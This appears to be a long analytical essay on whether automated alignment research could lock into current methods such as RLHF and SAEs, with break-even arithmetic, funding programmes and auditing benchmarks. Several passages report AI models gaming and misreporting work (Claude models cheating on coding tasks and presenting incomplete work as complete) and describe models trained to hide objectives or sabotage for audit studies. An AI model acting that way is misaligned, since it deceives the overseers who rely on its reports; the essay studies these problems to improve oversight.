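| Image recognition | Hand-designed features | Yes, from 2012 | Open contest and cheap GPUs | About a year |
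| Translation | Moses, phrase tables and Google's service | Yes, from about 2014 | Reusable texts and shared tests | Two to three years |
| Protein structures | Half a century of experiments | Yes, for prediction, from 2020 | Reusable results and a blind test | About two years |

The size of the investment does not explain much about how quickly a field abandons a method. Google had spent a decade on statistical translation and gave it up quickly. A shared test is not enough to ensure a quick change either, because speech researchers had one throughout and were still slow to switch.

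Each delay can be split into the time before the new method first clearly outperformed the old one and the time after. In speech, images and translation, people had tried neural networks 15 to 25 years before that point, but each field switched within a year or two after it. Most of the delay therefore came from producing the evidence that the new method was better. By the definition of lock-in used here, the short second period hardly counts. The long first period counts only to the extent that more effort would have shortened it, which is hard to estimate because neural networks also needed faster chips.

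This agrees with the two-method calculation, and with DeepMind's quick change of course on SAEs once mature linear probes had beaten them.

Once a better method had appeared, switching was easier because the tests accepted output from any method, the existing data was still useful, and those who paid for the change also gained from it. The first demonstration was often cheap too, as with the Toronto team's two GPUs. New reactor designs can't be demonstrated cheaply. Employers would have had to pay to retrain typists on a new keyboard, and the typists could then have taken that skill to another job.

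These cases are few and less independent than they look in the table. Speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation all switched to neural networks trained on GPUs between about 2010 and 2016, and each success encouraged the next. The sample also leaves out the worst kind of lock-in, where a field never develops a better method, because historians then have no later success to write about.

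### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Some of the old obstacles should be weaker for agents. An agent can start using an unfamiliar library by reading its documentation, whereas a typist needed weeks to learn a new keyboard. Cheap labour could also shorten the long period before a new method's first success, if a lack of labour is the cause of the delay. In 1995, agents could have tried many more network designs, but the computers of the time would still have limited what they could run.

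AI agents may be less likely than people to persist with an unpopular method. Neural networks survived years of unpopularity because a few people kept working on them. Bourlard and Morgan kept improving hybrid speech systems, and from 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a small network of researchers who were convinced the approach would work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped ideas within hours, and many copies of one model would probably drop the same ideas.

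The quick switches also depended on people having known answers to check methods against. ImageNet had labels, translators could supply reference texts, and experimenters had measured the proteins' structures. Alignment researchers have such answers for models they have trained to hide a known objective, but not for a capable model whose real objectives nobody knows. They might therefore be unable to show that a new method for that problem is better.

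## Whether lock-in could be reversed in time, and whether it would do harm

Speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation all switched methods within a year or two once neural networks clearly outperformed the alternatives. Alignment researchers may have much less time, because the decisive period that Hobbhahn describes could be as short as three months. Premise 4 is that they could not switch in time. Premise 5 is that current methods are not enough for the systems that matter most. If premise 5 is false, staying with those methods does little harm.

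### When a switch pays for itself

Suppose that a field has $T$ weeks left and makes one unit of progress a week with its current method. Switching to a better method stops all progress for $s$ weeks and then multiplies it by $r$. Staying yields $T$ units and switching yields $r(T-s)$, so the switch pays only if

$$T > \frac{rs}{r-1}$$

| Speed of the new method ($r$) | Weeks needed if switching takes 20 | Weeks needed if switching takes 2 | Longest switch that pays within 13 weeks |
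|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 220 | 22 | 1.2 weeks |
| 1.5 | 60 | 6 | 4.3 weeks |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 10.4 weeks |

If the new method is one and a half times as fast, a 20-week switch takes 60 weeks, counted from its start, to make up for the lost time, and a two-week switch takes six. Hobbhahn's shortest case is three months, or about 13 weeks, so the slow switch would be a mistake. The fast one would yield as much progress as 16.5 weeks of work with the old method, instead of 13.

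The formula is too pessimistic if some of the workforce can carry on as before. Developers can copy agents, so a few could build up the new method while the rest keep improving the old one. If the switch occupies only a share $q$ of the workforce, it pays when

$$T > s\left(1 + \frac{q}{r-1}\right)$$

With a fifth of the agents on the new method and $r = 1.5$, a 20-week switch needs 28 weeks instead of 60. This works only if the switch is slow because it involves waiting for things such as long training runs. If it is slow because there is a lot of work to do, assigning fewer agents makes it even slower.

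The formula also assumes that the old method keeps producing useful progress. If that method can produce no more, the field loses nothing by abandoning it, and switching is worthwhile as long as it leaves some time to use the new method. So the worse current methods are, the later the field can switch and still benefit.

### What agents can and cannot speed up

In the optimistic case, agents will make $s$ very small. Coding already takes much less work than it did, which is a reason to postpone research projects that consist mostly of engineering. If coding time halved every year, a switch that needed 20 weeks of coding today would need five in two years. An old codebase would be little obstacle if an agent could restructure it in a day. Hobbhahn expects later systems to supersede most of what people prepare, though those systems might replace it with a better version of the same thing.

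Once agents can write something like the SAE sandbox in an afternoon, existing code should cause less lock-in, but there is also less reason to write such code early.

However, writing code takes up only part of the 20 weeks. Suppose it takes 12 weeks and everything else takes eight. If agents write the code ten times as fast, $s$ falls to 9.2 weeks, and the time a method with $r = 1.5$ needs to break even falls from 60 weeks to about 28. Even if writing the code took no time, it would be 24 weeks, well over three months.

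Researchers who switch to a new method would have to spend some of the remaining time gathering evidence about it. After years of using a method, they know roughly where it fails and which test results to believe, but much of this knowledge does not transfer. They would have to repeat the tests with the new method, and faster coding does not shorten a long training run. A new method might also require changes to pretraining, and Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that experiments of that kind could quickly require a lot of computing power.

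People also have to understand the new method well enough to trust it, which may be the hardest part to speed up. In the comments on Joshua Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make safety work five to ten times as fast if they were cheap and quick enough. A critic replies that such tasks would then have to make up more than 90% of the work, because people often need to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it.

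The arithmetic supports the critic's general point. If agents do a share $p$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes $1/(1-p)$ times as fast. Agents would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one, and more if people spend time checking the results. Researchers who switch to an unfamiliar method probably have more to learn and check than those who extend a familiar one, so agents may speed up a switch less than they speed up ordinary research.

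### Noticing that a switch is needed

The calculation so far assumes that the field decides to switch on the first day. If it decides after $d$ weeks, its gain from switching is

$$(r-1)(T-d) - rs$$

With 13 weeks available, a two-week switch and $r = 1.5$, switching immediately gains 3.5 units. Each week of delay reduces the gain by half a unit, so it reaches zero after seven weeks. Even when switching is very quick, researchers therefore have to recognise the mistake early.

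In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect that lock-in would not be reversed in time. They consider a plan much like Leike's, in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next. Before deploying a new generation, developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research tries to sabotage it.

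The problem comes from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Noticing lock-in is also a fuzzy task of this kind.

Developers cannot easily train agents to do such tasks well. If they reward agents for research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will be those that people fail to see. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers will not be looking for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, which would let the model under test recognize the test.

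Developers also cannot rely on many agents to correct one another, because the agents share weights, training data and often a reward model, and their papers may share assumptions. Suppose that ten papers all report that a new model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but nobody may have thought to question others.

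Other fields have often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not have 18 years to correct a mistake, or a harmless experiment to reveal it. If they are too optimistic about alignment, the first clear sign of the error could be a misaligned system that developers have already deployed.

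A successful training method can make this worse. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that RLHF fixes some of the problems people can see and makes the rest harder to see, because it rewards a model whenever its evaluators overlook a problem. Researchers would then see fewer errors that might make them doubt the method.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with argument and report no experiment. The closest evidence is Greenblatt's account of working with Anthropic's models, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). On long tasks that are hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left out the difficult parts and presented the work as complete. Separate AI reviewers caught many of the simpler problems. But a reviewer's opinion of the work sometimes didn't match the actual progress, partly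 because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better.

This bears on premise 4 because a research leader who reads only the agents' reports would have little reason to switch methods if agents working on a stagnant one kept describing their results as progress. However, Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from one person's unusually demanding use of two models that already have successors. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

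Some alignment research avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that they tested their agents' methods on benchmarks chosen in advance, so nobody had to rely on open-ended judgement to decide whether the methods worked. But those benchmarks could not show whether the ten failures were the right ones to work on. As long as people still evaluate the most important results, they can notice an error that many agents share and change the agents' instructions. DeepMind's team made a similar change to its own research when it moved away from SAEs.

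Premise 4 is therefore weakest for code and tools, which agents can easily replace. It is much more plausible where researchers have to recognise, within weeks, that the progress they are measuring is not the progress their field needs.

### Anthropic's case that current methods can align early systems

How much lock-in matters depends on what current methods have to achieve. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that current methods can probably align early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. It says the best current evidence is that techniques like RLHF and Constitutional AI can do this without any deep breakthrough, at least under ideal circumstances. Nobody can predict whether a particular attempt will work, so the plan is to catch failures and try again.

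Developers would start with the usual fine-tuning and then audit the model by several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal features and testing it in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. If an audit turned up a warning sign, they would look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage with a change. They would keep monitoring the model after release. If their attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as best they could why alignment seemed infeasible.

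The plan thus includes a condition for giving up on current methods, although it doesn't specify how many failures would meet it. Its main weakness is that repeated attempts give misaligned models more chances to pass the checks. Suppose that each check misses one misaligned model in five and that the checks fail independently. A misaligned model then passes two checks 4% of the time and six checks about 0.006% of the time. If training keeps producing misaligned models, the chance that at least one of the first ten gets through is 34% with two checks and 0.06% with six. If all six checks missed the same models, the chance would be 89%.

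Anthropic makes the same point without figures. Developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times with excellent versions of all the proposed checks, but even a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks. Lock-in could therefore do harm even if RLHF is good enough to train the first systems. SAEs could be quite valuable as one of several different checks, but six audits that all depended on them might be worth little more than one.

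As evidence that failures are detectable, the essay cites the near absence of naturally occurring cases in which a model was misaligned in a way that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is somewhat reassuring, because so many people use these models that they would probably have noticed frequent, serious misbehaviour. But a model that hid its objectives well would not have produced such a case either. In one example from the essay, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model cheated on coding tasks, and changes to its fine-tuning reduced the cheating without eliminating it.

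After reading Anthropic's published reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, however, Greenblatt expected very well-aligned models but found them less aligned in use. Part of the discrepancy may come from Greenblatt's unusual way of using the models, and part from Anthropic tuning them to its own metrics and habits of use. So a developer can run many tests and still miss a problem that appears in a different kind of work. But Greenblatt sees no sign of deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, the failures the bumpers are mainly meant to catch.

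Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are particularly likely to appear when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because many more actions become possible, including hiding what they do. If alignment suddenly gets harder at that point, success with today's systems is weaker evidence about future ones.

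The bumpers essay accepts a similar view. It says that existing methods will probably work less well once systems are far better than people at reasoning, and that a system might find ways around the checks that no human tester would have thought of. It expects early AGI to be doing much of the safety research by then. On this view, premise 5 is false for the first systems and probably true for later ones, so the automated researchers would still have to find methods that go beyond the ones used to produce them.

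*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the work from here. It calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, and into alignment among large numbers of agents. It does not expect one clever idea to supply what is missing. If that is right, today's methods are inadequate, but a field that kept extending them might still be doing much of what it should. In that case Premise 5 would be true, but lock-in would not be very harmful.

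### Using current methods to reach better researchers

In Carlsmith's view, current methods also have an easier task than aligning a superintelligence. They need to produce AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, a goal Leike had called an alignment MVP. Carlsmith reasons that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this less capable system, which would make the rest of the work much faster.

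Carlsmith separates research by how people can evaluate it. They can test empirical alignment research with experiments, as in biology or physics, and often more quickly and cheaply than in other sciences. They have to judge conceptual research, such as identifying a new threat or designing an overall safety strategy, mainly by thinking and arguing about it. The history of philosophy suggests that people have a poor record of settling such questions. Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research, but is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated researchers safely will not.

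The plan is therefore to automate empirical research first and use it to find out how to trust AI with conceptual research. In one kind of experiment, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods of checking its work. If a method let them find the right answers in a field they could not judge directly, it might also help with alignment ideas that nobody can yet judge. In another kind of experiment, developers would train a model on moderately difficult problems and test it on harder ones that people could still check, which would give some evidence of how well it would do on problems too hard for people to check.

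If extending today's empirical methods leads to better ways of judging new ideas, some early lock-in would be harmless. But the agents would eventually have to shift from improving a measurable result to doing research that has no such measure. In the experiments so far, agents were much better at following scores than at judging a research direction. Carlsmith's order of work would leave people less time to correct agents that failed to make this shift.

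Carlsmith also argues that deep understanding and experiment are compatible, in reply to the objection that nobody can align a superintelligence by experiment without first understanding minds, values and intelligence much more deeply. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could still test its predictions. A new alignment paradigm that made testable predictions would be easier for agents to recognise than one that people could only argue about.

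Carlsmith's plan has no special remedy for a shortage of time. Rushing through alignment research while AI was rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous even with capable automated researchers, so Carlsmith wants developers to be able to slow down. In the break-even calculation, slowing down increases $T$. A 20-week switch to a method with $r = 1.5$ makes no sense with 13 weeks left but is well worth making with two years left.

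Clymer discusses in more detail how people might train AI to do research they cannot do themselves. One worry is that agents trained on human judgements will repeat human mistakes in more convincing language. To avoid this, Clymer proposes grading how agents reach their beliefs, for example whether they update sensibly on evidence and identify the important uncertainties. Graders should have no strong opinions on the training questions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then research and debate the questions that matter.

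Such agents should eventually give up a bad paradigm, because they would be good at noticing that their beliefs were wrong. Clymer also proposes that developers check this by withholding alignment research published from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it the agents discover. Epoch AI ran a small test of this kind in its experiment with SDPO. The better of two models achieved 15% of a withheld method's gain, which suggests that the models of mid-2026 were not ready.

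Clymer acknowledges that the argument depends on two conditions. The agents must not be seriously misaligned to begin with, and they must not become so as their research moves beyond what people can check. Clymer suggests that agents could monitor and correct one another, and compares this to human institutions, which often improve over time even though their members have conflicting goals. The critic in the comments thinks the comparison fails because people have long experience of how human motives change and no such experience with AI. The critic also doubts that graders can distinguish an agent that reasons well from one that has learned to look as if it does.

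Greenblatt sides with Clymer and estimates that if AIs did a huge amount of unglamorous machine learning research very well and at the right time, the risk of AI takeover might fall from 50% to 5%. The critic objects that the measures would tend to succeed or fail together. Four independent measures that each halved the risk would cut it from 50% to about 3%, but if all four worked in the same cases, the risk would fall only to 25%. Both the starting figure and the reduction are guesses, and the reduction depends on how varied the measures are. An automated workforce that kept to one family of methods would leave the risk closer to 25%.

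### Wentworth's argument that most current work misses the core problem

Wentworth rejects these plans because they postpone what he regards as the core of alignment. *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* explains this with a story about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps. While one looks for the main route, the others work on smaller parts of the trip. One plans a stretch along the coast and another finds a petrol station there. The best road turns out to run inland, so all of that coastal work is useless. Snacks are still useful, and so are directions to the hotel from each of the two likely roads into the city.

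Wentworth argues that work on a minor part of a problem must fit whatever solves the major part, or it will be "completely worthless", however well it is done. On this view, extending RLHF would be like planning the coast road before anyone knows where the main road runs, and agents would only produce more of that work faster. Method-neutral preparation would be like the snacks for the trip, which are useful on any route.

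In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth describes how a field can fill up with such work. One new researcher spends months on how to make a model reveal what it knows, finds the problem too hard to make progress on, and leaves for another field. Another spends the same time on AI debate, gets some small results and continues. The researchers who stay are those whose problems produce results, whether or not the results bear on the main difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that dropped ideas after a few failed experiments, and agents like these could drift in the same way much faster.

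Greenblatt objects that many fields have no single main problem. AI research advances through better data, architectures, optimisers and hardware, most of which people can improve separately and then combine. Five independent improvements of 10% each multiply to a gain of 61%. Paradigm shifts sometimes make earlier work obsolete in such fields, but they are infrequent, and Greenblatt does not think it is obvious that alignment will have one before AI can replace human researchers.

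Wentworth answers that AI research looks like this only because its main problem has already been solved. He considers it extremely obvious that alignment will go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence. He expects Greenblatt to dispute mainly the timing, but does not think the timing should decide the matter. He argues that people would need to prepare for the shift even if it came after AI had taken over most of the research, because they would have to recognise whether the AI's work would still hold under a new paradigm, and work that merely looked good could be fatal.

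Greenblatt thinks people could hand alignment research over to an AI without being able to judge every result. They could test the AI's judgement on other questions and defer to it if it did well enough, much as a patient can choose a good doctor without being able to check the diagnosis. Wentworth thinks this assumes the hard part is already done, because to hand over safely, people must already be able to tell good work from work that only looks good, and must know that the AI's more powerful successors will stay aligned too.

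Some of the readers' objections apply even if Wentworth is right about a central problem. One reader points out that a person who gives a particular route a 65% chance can reasonably plan for it. Similarly, if work on RLHF is worth twice as much as neutral work when RLHF survives, and nothing when it doesn't, it has the higher expected value as long as RLHF has a better than even chance of surviving. Wentworth's argument is strongest when nobody can list the possible solutions, let alone give them probabilities.

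Another reader adds a role missing from the story, someone who delays disaster so that others have time to work. A method that will fail on the hardest version of the problem may still hold off disaster until somebody solves it. Anthropic and Carlsmith want something close to this from current methods, and it is a reason not to call those methods worthless. But the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to work on the central problem, and under lock-in agents would use it for more work on current methods.

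There is little evidence to settle this disagreement because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can reduce known failures by extending current methods, which is evidence against the idea that such work achieves nothing. It is only weak evidence against Wentworth, who expects those methods to fix visible problems but doubts that the fixes will carry over. Premise 5 would be much better supported if hidden objectives, planted in models as a test, kept surviving as researchers scaled up today's methods.

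Greenblatt also suggests that developers could keep current alignment methods useful for longer by continuing to build AI with deep learning, even if another design would be more competitive. Greenblatt thinks that careful work within the current paradigm might then reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Wentworth thinks this is very unlikely to happen and is unsure whether it would work, but accepts that someone could try it. A company competing with others would have a strong reason to switch to the more competitive design.

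## Ways to prepare without narrowing the research

Preparation that leaves room for a new paradigm makes sense whether Wentworth or Greenblatt is right about the need for one, as long as it requires few resources. A remedy helps if it weakens even one of the five premises.

### Scoring results instead of methods

A benchmark can reward an agent for finding out something true about a model by any method. This weakens premise 1, because researchers who gave up SAEs could keep using the benchmark.

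The best-known example is Anthropic's auditing game from 2025. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams look for it with tools of their choice, without knowing what it is. In the first game, the flaw was a secret objective of exploiting weaknesses in how developers score models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

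People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning, so scoring by results does not put interpretability at a disadvantage from the start. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

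Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling a behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. One behaviour is flattering users, and another is quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

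With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, where it may reveal what it hides as an assistant. SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped with one group of models that opposed AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in eight of 16 attempts instead of one, but other tools raised this to 14 or 15. SAEScientist-Bench, by Tan and colleagues, accepts only SAE features as answers, so it can't be used to compare SAEs with other tools.

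The main objection is that these tests are proxies too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. Some published test models, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no explanation when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO and tried nine tools on both versions. One tool, the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were about to become its output, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool can therefore look good or bad because of how the test model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

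Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find its cause. Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. A second agent then predicted whether an edit would change a behaviour. SAEs and two other tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, although all three kinds of tool had helped in games with planted behaviours.

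Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk often appears in the activations as an out-of-place concept, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. But their own test is also a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. They excluded tools that change the model's activations because such tools could come close to running the experiment.

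These objections are good reasons to use several outcome tests, with models trained in different ways and some natural behaviours, rather than go back to reconstruction error, which is a worse proxy. Some of the tests should also include models with nothing wrong. Anthropic's trial of its own audit used three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, so that auditors could also be wrong by raising a false alarm.

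Outcome scores still depend on how much work has gone into each method. The raw-text tool that reached 58.0% was no better than chat until Sheshadri and colleagues added a second model to write varied prompts for it. A new method could score worse because it lacks such support, so testers should record how much work went into each entry.

This takes a moderate amount of work. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts per target model for each set, or roughly 11,600 short investigations by a small, cheap model. Designing the tests and getting the tools to work probably took much more effort than running the investigations.

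### Writing up other agendas

Agents can take up only the ideas they know about or can think of. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should therefore keep working on research that humans could not finish for decades. Even a very incomplete agenda gives people a direction to set for a capable AI, so they rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Vladimir_Nesov is thinking more of agent foundations, the theory of how an agent could reason and choose, than of interpretability, which may be useful sooner.

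This remedy changes what people prepare (premise 1) and uses the steering effect of preparation (premise 2) to favour other methods. Most replies to Vladimir_Nesov discuss whether anyone would follow the directions. Nikola Jurkovic thinks agents will pursue an agenda only if a lab's leaders, or agents those leaders defer to, decide that they should. Researchers with unusual ideas would then need credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Without these, all their work would probably be wasted.

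John Wentworth says this overstates lab leaders' importance. He argues that no company stays far ahead for long, and that if even one keeps selling access to its best models, outsiders can direct those models themselves. He therefore thinks outsiders should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade executives. Lucas Teixeira objects that the labs have far more computing power and would probably keep more of it for their own research once AI could do that work. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, adds that companies might stop offering their best models to the public. If progress sped up enough, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model.

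Whether computing power will limit alignment research probably depends on the agenda. Wentworth doubts that it will be a limit at all, which seems plausible for theory. A small group could afford to have agents work on decision theory, but not to pretrain a large model in a new way. Jurkovic's advice therefore matters most for expensive ideas.

The main objection to the remedy comes from Charbel-Raphaël, who argues that if powerful AI is only months or a few years away, working on distant theory takes time from monitoring, empirical safety work and policy. Charbel-Raphaël guesses that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Worse, the theory may be mistaken, and passing it on could entrench bad ideas. Researchers who have spent years on a theory also have a motive to believe that AI will finish it.

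The fear of entrenchment is reasonable, since a neglected agenda can lock agents in just as a popular one can. People can reduce the danger by presenting the agenda as a problem to solve, along with the failed attempts, the doubtful assumptions and a way to tell whether an answer works. One reader of the post similarly concludes that the most valuable things to hand over are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could ever work. Writing up several conflicting agendas would also help.

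Some of these agendas could come from the past. Mabrok suggests AI tools that match abandoned ideas with current problems, and gives an example from aerodynamics. The standard theory of lift depends on a wing having one sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a more general theory based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used but did not. An agent could search old literature for such cases far more thoroughly than a person could, but someone would still have to ask it to.

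### Reserving computing power

A company could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for alternatives to its main methods. This would weaken premise 4, because a field can switch faster to a method that somebody has already developed. Mabrok similarly wants science funders to give a fixed percentage of their budgets to work that challenges a field's basic assumptions, but does not specify the percentage.

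A simple calculation gives a rough idea of when this pays. Suppose that a company spends a share $s$ of its computing power on the search for a better method. With probability $p$ the search finds one that is $m$ times as productive, and the rest of the computing power then goes to that method. If progress is proportional to computing power, the search pays when

$$(1-s)\,\big[1+p(m-1)\big] > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p(m-1) > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

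For a share of 10%, the right-hand side is about 0.11. If the chance of success is 5%, the new method must be more than 3.2 times as productive as the old one. The table gives this minimum for other cases.

| Chance of success | 5% reserved | 10% reserved | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 12.1 | 26 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

In reality, a larger share should also raise the chance of success, so the columns are not strict alternatives.

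The assumption of proportional returns probably overstates the progress lost to the reserve, because the last tenth of a large budget usually achieves less than the first. If progress grew with the square root of computing power, giving up 10% of that power would reduce progress by only about 5%, and the minimum would fall from 3.2 to 2.1. But the formula also assumes that the new method is ready almost at once. If it arrived halfway through the available time, with the reserve kept up throughout, the minimum would rise to about 5.4.

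The case for the reserve also depends heavily on premise 5. If current methods contribute nothing to the hardest part of alignment, as Wentworth believes, the company loses nothing important by funding the reserve, so even a tiny chance of success justifies it. But an alternative is unlikely to be three times as productive if current methods are nearly sufficient.

The main objection to a small reserve is that it may achieve too little to change anyone's mind. In the two-method calculation, 10 units of labour brought B to only 22 points, far behind a well-prepared A. A manager who looked only at scores would end the experiment, even though B was improving much faster. A reserve is worth having only if the people in charge consider rates of improvement as well as scores, or protect the alternative long enough for it to catch up.

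### What funders support

Some funders already spread their money over several approaches. The first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, over £27 million was available by February 2026, or about £450,000 per project on average, including £5.6 million of new money from OpenAI.

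The Alignment Project also states its goals as outcomes, without mentioning RLHF or interpretability. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says applicants can aim either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if the systems try to, or to design systems that don't try.

Coefficient Giving gave what it calls its largest AI safety grant ever to a single organisation, Resolution (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and its computing needs. Resolution wants either to reach higher confidence in alignment or to find out why it is hard, and will pass on a small part of the money to other groups. The grant may well broaden the field, since Resolution is meant to compete with research at the large AI companies.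 But if Resolution's approach turns out to be wrong, a lot of money will have depended on one group's judgement.

Other programmes are smaller or more specialised. The teams that the British research agency ARIA backs in *Funded projects* include experts in category theory and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. Their work is very different from training on preferences. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on models with public weights. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, offices and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, partly to keep large companies from dominating research.

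These programmes give outsiders some of the independence that Wentworth hopes for, but none of them reserves a share of a large company's computing power, which would be needed to address Teixeira's objection.

### Keeping agents apart

People can also address premise 3 by giving agents different directions, rejecting proposals that are too conventional, or using models from several companies. In the alignment experiments, vague directions helped, detailed ideas did not keep agents on different approaches for long, and a novelty filter had mixed effects.

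That filter could not tell when proposals repeated one another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, describe a way to deal with this. Their system suggests research directions to human researchers. It generates several candidates for each person and estimates how well each one fits that person's skills and knowledge. It then makes its selections one at a time, choosing the researcher $r$ and direction $d$ with the highest value of

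$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \text{sim}(d,d')$$

where $A$ is the fit, $S$ is the set of directions already chosen, and sim measures how similar two descriptions are. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.2 and that one candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.7 to something already chosen. It scores 0.66. A candidate with a slightly worse fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.68 and wins.

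Xu and colleagues tested this on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting direction, the penalty made the directions slightly more varied, reducing the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. The directions kept 99.9% of their fit. However, an AI model estimated the fit, and the study did not test whether the more varied directions led to better research.

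The same rule would be easy to apply to automated researchers, with expected usefulness in place of fit. It would have to apply throughout a project, because the agents' approaches in the August experiments became similar again after about 20 methods. The main objection is that variety can be superficial. Two SAE designs with very different descriptions are still SAEs, and a penalty on similar wording would not apply to them. Using different companies' models should help to the extent that their training differs, but they were trained on much of the same literature. The penalty also wastes effort if one approach is best, so it makes more sense early in a project than near a deadline.

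### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before starting a line of work, researchers could write down which results would make them end it. A group improving SAEs might have agreed in 2024 to stop designing new ones if the best design lost to linear probes on three practical tasks. Such a rule would weaken premises 3 and 4, because agents would not have to judge whether a method had failed, and managers could not keep changing what counts as failure. It would also give agents an accepted way to report failure, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did not have.

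A rule takes a few hours to write and has to name a test, a rival method, an amount of labour and a date. Someone outside the project should decide whether the result meets the rule's condition, since people who want a method to win can usually find a reason to continue.

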